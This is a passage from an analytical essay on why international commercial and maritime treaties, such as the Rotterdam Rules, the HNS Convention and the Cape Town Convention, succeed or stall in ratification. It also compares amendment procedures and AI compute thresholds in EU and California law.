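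Critics also objected to the convention's length. The sea transport working group of FIATA, the international federation of freight forwarders, called it "far too complicated" and expected courts in different countries to read it differently. The group accepted that ending the navigation defence and raising the cap would help cargo owners, but thought a short amendment to an older convention could have achieved the same. FIATA took no official position because its members work under such different laws. The delegates replied that the extra articles cover matters such as delivery and electronic documents, where firms already face different national rules.

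### Why only five states have joined

The Dutch Treaty Database lists the five as Spain (2011), Togo (2012), the Republic of the Congo (2014), Cameroon (2017) and Benin (2019), which leaves the convention 15 short of its threshold.

Opposition from the losing side explains the stalling of the Rotterdam Rules less well than that of the Hamburg Rules. Shippers were divided. The American League and the Nigerian Shippers' Council supported the convention, and *A Latin-American Response to the "Declaration of Montevideo"* noted that no shippers' association in the region had signed the declaration. The European shipowners' association told Lloyd's List that some major members of the European Shippers' Council were also in favour. The shipowners themselves urged every EU state to ratify. If hostile shippers were the main obstacle, countries where shipowners have the most political influence should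 have ratified. Denmark, Greece and Norway are such countries, and all three signed on the first day, but none has ratified.

The length of the Rotterdam Rules may have done more harm by adding opponents. A convention that dealt only with carriers' liability at sea would have given freight forwarders and port terminals little reason to object. The Rotterdam Rules covered the whole journey, which threatened terminal operators who had been free to set their own terms. The Group opposed to the Rotterdam Rules (2014) quoted the view of the Canadian maritime lawyer William Tetley, in a tribute to him, that it might have been wiser to modernise the liability rules, add electronic documents and stop there. But a narrow text can fail too. The Hamburg Rules were much shorter, and the large trading nations rejected them.

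The Accra Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents, UNCITRAL's next transport treaty, may provide a better test. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2025, and it lets firms use one tradable document for any mode of transport. According to the transport insurer TT Club, the convention does not change existing rules on carriers' liability. It needs only ten ratifications to enter into force.

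Another explanation is that the older rules work well enough. The European Shippers' Council saw nothing in the new text to justify leaving the amended Hague Rules, and the opponents' group argued that common law countries would not want to swap settled precedents for more than 90 new articles. Supporters say that the present mixture wastes money on disputes over which rules apply. The CMI's example is the *Superior Pescadores*, a ship whose cargo of machinery shifted in the Bay of Biscay, causing losses of about $3.6 million. The parties went as far as the English Court of Appeal, which ruled in 2016 on whether the original or the amended Hague Rules applied. The carrier had already accepted liability up to the amended cap, and the cargo owners wanted another $200,000, less than 6 per cent of the loss. The case shows that the confusion is real, though the sums in dispute can be modest. The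 CMI gives no estimate of the total cost, so governments cannot easily tell how much ratification would save.

Finally, many states may be waiting for one another. The CMI reports that Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have passed laws that would let them ratify once they decide that their major trading partners have done so. These laws are stronger evidence than a minister's promise, because parliaments spent time on them. The situation closely matches the stalled version of the five-state example.

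The 20-state threshold makes it less risky to ratify early, but any 20 states count, however little they trade. To join, Denmark would have to renounce its older treaty, and it could then be bound alongside Togo and Benin while Germany and the United States kept to older rules. Even if all four of the prepared countries ratified, the convention would have only nine parties. The CMI says many other countries are ready to follow a major trading nation such as the United States. But it has campaigned for ratification for years, and a government can say it is ready without committing to ratify.

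Waiting therefore seems to best explain why countries that signed have not ratified, while satisfaction with the older rules better explains why others, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, never signed. The two reinforce each other, because the satisfied countries are the partners that the others are waiting for. The convention's supporters have also turned to other treaties. In *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' global association, and the CMI named four priority conventions for 2025 to 2027 and put the Rotterdam Rules on a secondary list.

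### Vague or captured?

The American law professor Paul Stephan criticises uniform commercial law more generally. He argues that such negotiations tend to produce either vague texts, because delegates who disagree settle for wording that each can interpret differently, or texts that serve whichever interest group has captured the process. Either way, in his view, firms would often do better under competing national laws.

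The Hague Rules give some support to the charge of capture. A private association did much of the drafting, and the list of defences came from the carriers' own clauses. But cargo owners were strong enough to make the voluntary rules compulsory, and the result spread further than either of its successors. A text that favours one group can therefore still be worth adopting if it leaves the other better off than the alternatives would.

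The charge of vagueness applies better to the Hamburg Rules. Their test of "all measures that could reasonably be required" leaves far more to a judge than a list of defences does. But the shipowning countries could see that the test would cost them money, and its vagueness was not their main complaint.

The Rotterdam Rules fit neither description well. Critics mostly complained that the rules were too detailed, and no single side won. Carriers gave up the navigation defence and accepted a higher cap on their liability. But organised groups did shape the text. The American shippers attended every session between 2002 and 2008, and the volume contract suited their existing practices. The European Shippers' Council, according to the League, joined in only near the end.

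Where the delegates could not agree, they usually left the matter out or made it optional. They could not find a workable limit on what a shipper owes for causing delay, so they left that liability to national law. States have to opt in to the chapters on courts and arbitration, because making them compulsory would have led to fewer ratifications. The definition of a volume contract has no minimum quantity for much the same reason. These gaps reduced the uniformity the rules offered without winning over the states that had objected.

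## How technology outdates a rule and amendments divide its members

The drafters of the Hague Rules expected dockers to load cargo by hand in crates, sacks and barrels, so they capped a carrier's liability at £100 per package. By the 1960s shippers were packing hundreds of cartons into a single steel container, and it was unclear whether the cap applied to each carton or to the whole container. When technology outdates a national statute, parliament can change the law for everyone at once. A convention's members can also agree on an amendment, but under the general law of treaties it binds only those that accept it. The rest keep the old text, so members can end up bound by different versions of the same rule.

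### Containers, gold and two amendments

The Hague Rules limit a carrier's liability to £100 per package but do not define "package". A carrier that lost a container of 400 television sets owed at most £100 if the container was the package, and up to £40,000 if each set was. Courts tried different tests. In the 1970s a federal appeals court in New York looked at whether the shipper's own cartons could have made the voyage without the container. If they could not, it treated the container as the package. Inflation had meanwhile made the £100 worth much less.

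In February 1968 a conference in Brussels adopted a protocol that dealt with both problems. The amended text is known as the Hague-Visby Rules. Its container clause treats the whole container as one package unless the bill of lading lists what is inside, in which case each listed package counts (Muscat Azzopardi, 2020, *Legal Drafting Project*). A shipper can therefore protect itself by writing "400 television sets" on the bill instead of "one container of electrical goods". The protocol also raised the cap to 10,000 gold francs per package or 30 gold francs per kilogram, whichever is higher.

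The gold franc was a unit of account equal to 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure. The drafters chose it because gold would hold its value when currencies did not, but it worked only while gold had one price. In the 1970s the market price rose far above the official one, so the cap of 10,000 francs per package could equal two very different sums. The legal database i-law lists the sterling equivalents under British government orders as £468.70 per package and £1.40 per kilogram, close to the caps' value at the official price. At the market price the caps would have been several times higher.

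A second protocol, signed in Brussels on 21 December 1979, replaced gold francs with special drawing rights (SDR) at 15 francs to one SDR, which gives the present caps of 666.67 SDR per package and 2 SDR per kilogram. That settled the conversion but removed the protection against inflation, since the SDR loses value along with the currencies in its basket.

Both protocols needed fresh ratifications, and they entered into force in 1977 and 1984. CMI counts 29 ratifications for the first and 25 for the second, against 89 for the original. Britain and Belgium moved to the amended rules, and Australia adopted both protocols in its *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act* (1991). The United States joined neither, and its 1936 statute still caps liability at $500 per package. As a result, the limit on a claim for the same lost cargo can depend on which court hears it. If a container with 20 listed packages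 weighing 10,000 kg in total disappears between Felixstowe and Baltimore, an American court would cap the claim at $10,000, while an English court would cap it at 20,000 SDR, about $28,000 at $1.40 to the SDR.

Standard forms add to the confusion, because many bills of lading still refer to the 1924 rules by name. The bill in the *Superior Pescadores* case applied the Hague Rules "as enacted in the country of shipment", which was Belgium. The trial judge thought this meant the original rules, but the Court of Appeal held that it meant the amended ones. In a 2022 Australian case about the ship *Dijksgracht*, the judge identified six possible regimes before holding that the carrier could limit its liability to £100. The cargo owner appealed. Justice Yeldham, an Australian judge, had warned in 1983 that shippers might have to work under three conventions at once.

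### One lost container under each text

The Felixstowe container shows how much the texts now differ. Suppose the 20 packages are equally heavy, the carrier has no defence, and the goods are worth more than any of the caps. Under the SDR Protocol, the owner gets the higher of the package figure, 20 × 666.67 = 13,333 SDR, and the weight figure, 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 SDR.

| Text | By package | By weight | Most the carrier owes |
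|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules (1924) | £2,000 | No weight limit | £2,000, or far more if the £100 means gold |
| Hague-Visby Rules (1968) | 200,000 gold francs | 300,000 gold francs | 300,000 gold francs |
| Hague-Visby Rules with SDR Protocol (1979) | 13,333 SDR | 20,000 SDR | 20,000 SDR |
| Hamburg Rules (1978) | 16,700 SDR | 25,000 SDR | 25,000 SDR |
| Rotterdam Rules (2008) | 17,500 SDR | 30,000 SDR | 30,000 SDR |

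The Hamburg figures follow from article 6 of the text published by the United Nations (1994), and the Rotterdam figures from article 59 of the Rotterdam convention. Both conventions have container clauses much like the 1968 clause. The Hague Rules have none, so if a court treated the container as the package, the £2,000 would fall to £100.

The uncertainty in the first row comes from article 9 of *The Hague Rules*, under which the sums in the convention are "gold value". The cap can be read as £100 in today's money or as the value of the gold in 100 sovereigns, about 732 grams. The English High Court took the second view in a 1988 case about the ship *Rosa S*. At an illustrative gold price of $4,000 an ounce, the cap would be about $94,000 per package and nearly $1.9 million for the container, so the oldest text would give the cargo owner more than any of the SDR texts. British shipowners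 and insurers had avoided the problem for decades by agreeing in 1950 to fix the cap at £200 between them.

The container clause makes no difference to this claim under the SDR Protocol, because the weight method would give 20,000 SDR even if the bill had listed nothing. The clause matters for packages lighter than 333 kg, the weight at which the two methods give the same result. If the same 10,000 kg were packed in 400 cartons of 25 kg, the owner could recover up to 266,667 SDR with the cartons listed and 20,000 SDR without.

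### Amendments that bind unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had the same trouble with its early treaties. An amendment usually needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, a requirement IMO blames for long delays. The more states joined a treaty, the harder it became to update, and amending it could require more acceptances than had been needed to bring it into force.

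The agency's main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974, uses a procedure called tacit acceptance to amend its technical rules on matters such as fire protection and lifeboats. A committee open to all parties adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A third of the parties can instead call for a conference, which adopts amendments by the same majority, according to the text on i-law. Governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

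A government that does not object is therefore treated as consenting, so one that is too busy to respond no longer delays the others. The committee adopted amendments on watertight integrity in November 2020, and IMO lists their starting date as 1 January 2024. By contrast, the first Hague protocol took nine years to come into force, and it then applied only to the few states that had ratified it.

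The main objection to tacit acceptance is that a country can acquire new duties without a vote in its parliament, perhaps because a small maritime administration missed the deadline to object. SOLAS reduces this risk by requiring express acceptance for changes to its general provisions and by letting an objecting state stay out of a particular change. Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* nonetheless treats the procedure as a key mechanism for keeping shipping law up to date.

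Governments have used tacit acceptance to raise liability caps as well as to update technical rules such as lifeboat standards, even though a higher cap always leaves someone worse off. In 2012 an IMO committee raised the caps on a shipowner's total liability for an accident by 51 per cent, and the new caps took effect in 2015. The Rotterdam Rules could have included a similar procedure for cargo claims, but the final text has none.

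### The vehicle agreement

Under the 1958 UN vehicle agreement, whose parties choose which regulations to apply, silence also counts as consent. Since a 2017 revision, adopting a regulation or amendment has required a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting. An amendment then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties that apply the regulation raise objections within six months.

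Mutual recognition gives governments a reason to adopt new versions of a regulation, because a country on the latest version may refuse approvals issued under an older one. The agreement is still gaining members, and Cambodia joined in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But because each party chooses which regulations to apply, the members never have quite the same law.

Driverless cars did not fit many of the regulations, which were written for vehicles with a driver, a steering wheel and pedals. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE vehicle forum amended roughly 90 of them to also cover vehicles without such controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). On the same day it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems.

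Those rules require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that its automated driving system drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service and fit a device that records safety data. Because the rules do not prescribe particular sensors or software, they should go out of date more slowly than a numerical limit, although two authorities may well judge the same evidence differently.

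The forum tries to write rules before an industry has settled on a design. In The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024), François Guichard, secretary of the forum's working party on automated vehicles, pointed out that the regulations on electric cars were ready before the cars reached the market. The lead was shorter for driverless cars, because robotaxis were already carrying passengers in American cities.

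The legal route for driverless cars is more complicated than for brakes or lamps. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley explained that the driving text is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. The United States, China and Canada belong to that agreement but not to the 1958 one. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition, and each party has to put the regulation into its own law. Xinhua reported in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) that China is already preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves in some or most conditions. An American robotaxi that meets the global text may therefore need further work to operate in Shanghai.

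News reports also differ on when the rules start. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date would fit a parallel regulation under the 1958 agreement, whose parties have six months to object.

### Thresholds of computing power

Like a package limitation, a threshold of computing power measures something that technology can redefine. Legislators want the strictest duties to fall on the developers of the most capable AI models, but "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so they use the amount of computing as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California sets its line at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns from scored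 attempts at tasks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it. But better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year, which no longer exceeds California's threshold. After four years it would take fewer than 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too.

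The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This procedure is very close to tacit acceptance. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

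In California the legislature has to act to change the definition of a covered developer. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust it by regulation, but an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report. The state's technology department must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but the legislature can ignore them.

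The United States also had a federal compute threshold for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the Commerce Department update the figure. Because the threshold was set by executive order, it was easy to update but just as easy for the next president to cancel, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

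When California passed its law in 2025, lawyers expected its computing threshold to cover too many developers. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned that cheaper computing could bring more models into scope. Developers seemed to expect the same. In March 2025, Willison (2025) published a statement from Anthropic that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that later models would be much bigger.

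On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations as about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On Kaplan's account, the gap is much smaller for most Claude models.

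backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed Anthropic's clarification that the low figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's count does, so a difference in counting does not explain it. The figure applies to "most" models, not all, and another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. This matters legally because a single model above the line makes its developer a frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million. But the duty to report on each new frontier model does not cover models below the line, however capable they are.

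Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set common limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it improves when methods improve. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss any gains from that stage. A law would also need a common test text and someone to check the results, because developers would otherwise measure loss on different data.

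Unlike the parties to SOLAS, the EU and California have no shared committee to revise their thresholds, whatever unit they use. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is already above the EU's threshold and below California's. California's department must consider widely accepted national and international standards when it makes its recommendations, which may bring the two thresholds closer, but neither legislature has promised to follow the other.

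## Why signed treaties go unratified and what gets them through

Under tacit acceptance, governments don't have to ratify each amendment to a treaty, but they must first have joined it. Many conventions, like the Rotterdam Rules, receive signatures but few ratifications. Lawyers and officials negotiate a convention, but ratification needs a minister willing to sponsor it and, usually, a parliament with time to consider it.

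### Getting onto the agenda

After signature, officials work out how the convention would change national law, consult firms and lawyers, and draft any bill needed. The government then decides whether to give the bill parliamentary time. *Political barriers in the ratification of international commercial law conventions* (Hoekstra, 2021) treats reaching the agenda and getting through parliament as separate hurdles. A convention can fail at the agenda stage without anyone voting against it.

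The people who know a convention best are badly placed to help get it ratified. Drafters are specialists who draft alongside their main jobs, and delegates are more often academics than diplomats. The drafting bodies also have little money for promotion. Herbert Kronke once said that UNIDROIT's annual budget for promoting its texts covered three transatlantic air fares.

Voters do not press for commercial treaties either. Hoekstra borrows the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a short period when a problem that people want solved, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. A nuclear accident can open a window for a safety law, but Hoekstra finds it hard to think of an event that would open one for contract law, where the cost of legal differences is spread thinly over many deals. She thinks even Brexit affects commerce too slowly, and in ways too disputed,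 to create such a window.

A convention therefore depends on lobbying, and the large companies best able to lobby often have the least reason to, because they can afford advice on foreign law. Small firms would gain more from a common text but cannot campaign alone, so they need a trade association to lobby for them.

A treaty can go unratified because nobody campaigns for it, as happened with the UN sales convention (CISG) in the United Kingdom. States signed the convention in 1980 and it entered into force in 1988, but the UK has never joined. The official position was that it would ratify when Parliament had time. The government consulted on ratification in 1989 and 1997, and received 55 and 36 replies. Most respondents favoured ratification, as did the country's two law reform commissions, but with so few replies a minister could reasonably conclude that few people cared either way. Some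 lawyers also thought the text too close to continental law and feared that joining would make London less important as a centre for arbitration.

Japan considered joining the CISG from the early 1990s, but it did not take effect there until 2009. Japanese businesses at first opposed the unfamiliar law, but they came to support it as their trading partners used it more, and then pressed for accession.

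The United States often helps draft commercial conventions that it then does not ratify. Hoekstra cites a 2007 count by the American law professor Amelia Boss, who found that the country had ratified one of ten UNIDROIT conventions and three of eight from UNCITRAL. Part of the reason is constitutional. Most commercial law is state law, which a federal treaty overrides, so some states have lobbied against ratification. The government has also cited a lack of demand. When Switzerland suggested in 2012 that UNCITRAL consider a broader contract convention, American officials replied that neither lawyers nor businesses had asked for one.

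A convention is easier to block than to ratify, because opponents only have to keep a bill off a crowded legislative agenda. Hoekstra concludes that existing law usually stays in place when interests compete, as it did with the Hamburg Rules. Her account of the Rotterdam Rules is less convincing. She largely blames the shipping industry, but shipowners' associations supported the text. She does also note that American port authorities lobbied against it.

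The CISG also suggests that a convention can spread without an organised sponsor. It had 93 parties by 2021, although no industry had much reason to promote it because every company is both a buyer and a seller. The lack of a sponsor seems to have slowed ratification in some countries without preventing it in most. Hoekstra notes that successful conventions tend to have 90 or more parties and unsuccessful ones fewer than 20, with few in between. That would fit the idea that each adoption makes the next more worthwhile, but the pattern is loose, since the road haulage convention and the Hamburg Rules both fall in between.

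### What a threshold protects and what it costs

A high entry-into-force threshold makes it less risky to ratify early, but trade and technology may change before the treaty takes effect, and the first states to ratify may have used parliamentary time for nothing. A low threshold lets courts start applying the text and officials set up any institutions it needs, but the first members may change their law for the sake of very few partners.

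Gopalan's *Transnational Commercial Law* suggested requiring fewer ratifications so that treaties take effect sooner. His example was the Cape Town Convention of 2001, a UNIDROIT treaty on lending against aircraft and other mobile equipment, which needs only three. But according to ICAO's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, the convention applies to a type of equipment only once a separate protocol for that equipment is in force. The aircraft protocol needed eight ratifications, so in practice that was the threshold for aircraft.

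The CISG needed ten parties to enter into force. China, Italy and the United States ratified together on 11 December 1986, bringing the total to eleven, and the convention took effect just over a year later. Hoekstra reports that American membership is said to have played an important part in attracting others. A and B could also break the deadlock in the five-state example by ratifying together.

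A threshold can also be based on something other than the number of states. If a treaty sets up a fund, for example, the drafters may want to be sure that enough contributors will share the cost.

### The hazardous cargo convention

The HNS Convention covers damage from hazardous and noxious substances carried by sea, such as chemicals and liquefied gas. States agreed on a first version in 1996 and revised it with a protocol in 2010, but neither text had entered into force by the start of 2026.

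Under the convention, a shipowner pays for damage up to a limit even if nobody was at fault, and must carry insurance. If the damage exceeds that limit, an international fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of 250 million SDR per accident, or about $360 million. Companies that receive hazardous cargo in the member states finance the fund after an accident, in proportion to what they receive.

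This makes it expensive to belong to a small group. Suppose an accident costs the fund 80 million SDR, divided equally among all tonnes of contributing cargo. If the members together receive 20 million tonnes a year, the levy is 4 SDR per tonne, and a company that imports 500,000 tonnes pays 2 million SDR. If they receive 40 million tonnes, the levy halves and the company pays 1 million SDR.

The threshold therefore had three parts, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). At least twelve states had to join, four of them each with a fleet of at least 2 million units of gross tonnage, a measure of ship size. Together, the members had to have received at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the previous year. A state must report its cargo when it ratifies and every year after that, because the total can't be checked without these reports.

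Before April 2026 the convention had eight parties: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway, Slovakia, South Africa and Türkiye. Five of them had large enough fleets, so the shipping condition was already met. According to IMO's *Belgium, Germany, the Kingdom of Netherlands and Sweden deposit ratifications* (2026), the eight had received a little over 22 million tonnes of cargo in 2024. The convention still needed four more states and almost 18 million more tonnes of cargo to enter into force.

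Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their ratifications together during a meeting of IMO's legal committee that April. They raised the number of parties from eight to the required twelve and added almost 28 million tonnes of cargo. By 29 May all twelve had filed their reports, which totalled 49,484,117 tonnes. This started an 18-month wait, and the convention will enter into force on 29 November 2027. Finland became the thirteenth party on 30 June 2026.

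The change in 2026 was that four governments acted at the same time, under the same text and threshold as before. Geography may explain why. Antwerp and Rotterdam compete for the same chemical cargo, so if the Netherlands had joined without Belgium, an importer could have avoided the levy by unloading in Antwerp. Ratifying together removed that risk for both ports.

The container ship *Solong* struck the tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast in March 2025, which may also have helped by opening a policy window. A photograph of the accident illustrates IOPC Funds' *Date for entry into force of 2010 HNS Convention confirmed* (2026). But neither that announcement nor IMO's attributes the ratifications to the accident, and bills in four countries would normally take more than a year to prepare.

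The threshold protected importers in the first countries to ratify from paying for large accidents almost alone. But it has also left anyone harmed by a chemical spill in those countries without the fund for the sixteen years since the 2010 protocol.

### Aircraft finance and a reward for joining

A state that joins the Cape Town Convention gets cheaper credit for its airlines, which is a more direct incentive than uniformity. An airline usually buys a jet with borrowed money or leases it, and the jet serves as security. If the airline stops paying, the jet may be in any of a dozen countries, and some of their courts may not recognise the lender's claim or may take years to enforce it. Lenders charge more for that uncertainty or refuse to lend.

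The convention and its Aircraft Protocol create an "international interest" in an aircraft, which all member states must recognise. A lender records it in an online registry in Dublin, run by Aviareto, a joint venture between the Irish government and the aviation technology firm SITA. A registered interest generally takes priority over an unregistered one, even if the lender who registered knew about the unregistered one. A bank can therefore search the registry before lending $50 million and see who would be paid ahead of it.

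If the airline defaults, the lender can take possession of the aircraft, sell or lease it, or have it removed from the national register and flown out of the country. When a state joins, it declares which rule will apply if an airline becomes insolvent. Under the stricter rule, the administrator must make good the defaults or hand over the aircraft within a fixed period, such as 60 days, which courts cannot extend. Under the milder rule, a court can decide the terms on which the lender recovers the aircraft.

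Export credit agencies, the public bodies that lend to foreign buyers of a country's goods or guarantee their loans, began to reward ratification before the protocol was in force. FlightGlobal reported that the US Export-Import Bank had cut the premium it charges to cover the risk of default on large aircraft from 3 to 2 per cent for airlines in countries that had ratified, to encourage others to do so. The saving was about $1 million per aircraft. The United States had just become the fifth country to ratify, after Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Panama. It ratified in 2004, so Cape Town is presumably the single UNIDROIT convention in Boss's count.

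The main aircraft-exporting countries later wrote a discount into their common rules on export credit, which the OECD administers. According to the Aviation Working Group's *ASU Summary 2011* (2019), an airline can get up to 10 per cent off the minimum premium if its country has ratified the convention, properly implemented it and made the "qualifying declarations". If the premium on a $50 million loan were $5 million, the full discount would save the airline $500,000.

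The reward depends on what a state does after ratification. The OECD's *Cape Town List* (2018) recorded that Afghanistan had made the declarations but had not confirmed implementation, so its airlines did not qualify for it, while Angola's and Australia's did. Private lenders also watch what courts do. India joined in 2008 but did not pass an act giving effect to the treaty's protections until 2025.

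UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Cape Town Convention and the Aircraft Protocol* (2026) lists 90 parties to the convention and 87 to the protocol as of 17 April 2026. Seychelles, Syria and Zimbabwe joined the convention but none of its protocols, so it does not yet apply to any equipment for them. They had no prospect of a discount, which suggests that governments sometimes ratify for other reasons.

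### What the studies of financing costs found

Before the Cape Town treaty existed, its supporters could show governments a 1998 study by the economists Anthony Saunders and Ingo Walter, which estimated that the treaty would likely save $4 billion a year in borrowing costs. The Aviation Working Group, an industry body whose co-chairs come from Airbus and Boeing, commissioned the study with the airlines' association IATA and the UN aviation agency ICAO.

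Saunders, Srinivasan and Walter returned to the question in *Innovation in International Law and Global Finance* in 2006, when the protocol took effect. They found that bonds backed by collateral paid about 2.6 percentage points less interest than unsecured bonds. They assumed that the treaty would let every airline switch from unsecured to secured borrowing and cut its interest rate by 2.5 points. Boeing expected airlines to buy $2 trillion of aircraft over 20 years, and on those purchases they estimated a saving of between $267 billion and $299 billion in present value, or 13 to 15 per cent.

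These figures are projections that rest on a generous central assumption. The study acknowledges that airlines in the United States and Canada could already borrow on similar terms, and without those two countries and the United Kingdom the range fell to between $149 billion and $223 billion. Some country results are implausible, such as Brazil saving at least $53 billion on aircraft worth $32.5 billion. This is probably because one version of the calculation compares domestic lending rates, which in Brazil included high inflation, with a dollar rate. The study also could not measure the effects of ratification, because almost no country had ratified.

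Evidence from the market is mixed. Airfinance Journal's *Lawyers Guide 2015* reported that nearly all the non-American airlines that had issued one common type of aircraft-backed bond had relied on the treaty. Some lawyers thought Turkish Airlines might have struggled to sell its first such bond if Turkey had not ratified. But leasing companies, which have to repossess aircraft, said they paid the treaty little or no attention. Corporate Jet Investor's *The road to Cape Town was paved with good intentions* pointed to a lack of court decisions and to cases where local institutions had misapplied the treaty.

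If the projections are roughly right, the official discount is a small part of the benefit. In the example above, it saves one cent per dollar borrowed, while secured borrowing is projected to save about 13 to 15 cents. The discount may still matter more, because a finance ministry can count on it if the country meets a published list of conditions, whereas cheaper private lending depends on how investors judge the country.

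### UNIDROIT texts without a comparable reward

Three other UNIDROIT finance treaties offer a rough test of whether the reward made the difference. Two date from 1988, and one of these covers financial leasing, in which a finance company buys equipment that a business has chosen and rents it to that business. The other covers factoring, in which a firm sells its unpaid invoices for immediate cash. The third treaty is the Space Protocol, which extends the Cape Town Convention to satellites and other space assets.

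| Text | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing convention | 1988 | 3 | 1995 | About 10 |
| Factoring convention | 1988 | 3 | 1995 | About 10 |
| Aircraft Protocol | 2001 | 8 | 2006 | 87 |
| Space Protocol | 2012 | 10 | No | 1 |

The low thresholds of 1988 did not attract many members. The Space Protocol compares more closely with the Aircraft Protocol, because both belong to the same convention and rely on a registry and similar remedies. According to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026), Paraguay is its only party, and Burkina Faso, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe have signed.

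States can get an export credit discount for joining the Aircraft Protocol but not the Space Protocol. The satellite industry also opposed the Space Protocol, while aircraft manufacturers, lessors and banks helped to write the Aircraft Protocol and have campaigned for it ever since. Nearly every country has an airline, but few have companies that borrow against satellites. Satellites are also harder to repossess, because a lender needs command codes and licences to take control of them.

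The United Kingdom never found time to ratify the CISG, but it ratified Cape Town in 2015. The Aviation Working Group had commissioned a study of Cape Town's benefits to Britain, *Accession to the CTC by the UK* (Linetsky, 2010), which estimated that extra legal fees would be at most £5,000 per transaction and would last no more than a year. Ministers thus had an organised group asking for Cape Town and an estimate of its costs and benefits, whereas for the CISG they had 36 replies to a consultation.

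The best evidence that the discount mattered comes from Canada and Australia. Aviation Finance's *Canada and Australia ratify the Cape Town Convention* reported that the new export credit rules had helped to speed up long-delayed ratification in both countries, although it also credited a fall in some banks' lending in dollars. The discount probably brought some countries in sooner and led them to choose the declarations that lenders wanted. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 87 parties and one, because industry support differed just as much. The effects of the discount and industry support are also hard to separate, since the aviation industry had long argued that the treaty reduced lenders' risk and that credit terms should reflect this.

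### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by assessing and reducing risks. The treaty is much more general than frontier AI safety rules because it does not set a computing threshold or require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

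The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as one, and the EU is not a Council of Europe member. The convention therefore still needs four more ratifications, including three from the fifteen signatories that are members.

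Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could supply all four. The convention would then bind the EU and four countries without a leading AI developer. The threshold has no equivalent of the HNS Convention's 40 million tonnes of cargo, which ensured that the treaty would start only when it covered enough of the activity it was meant to regulate. A treaty on frontier AI could set a similar condition, for example that its parties be home to developers responsible for a given share of the computing used to train the largest models. But that could give the United States or China a veto over the start of the treaty, and it might not take effect for years, as happened with the HNS Convention.

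The convention's exemptions make it easier for states to join. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters most for frontier AI safety, because much of the testing that safety rules require happens before release.

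States can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act, so ratification added little or nothing to what developers in Europe already had to do.

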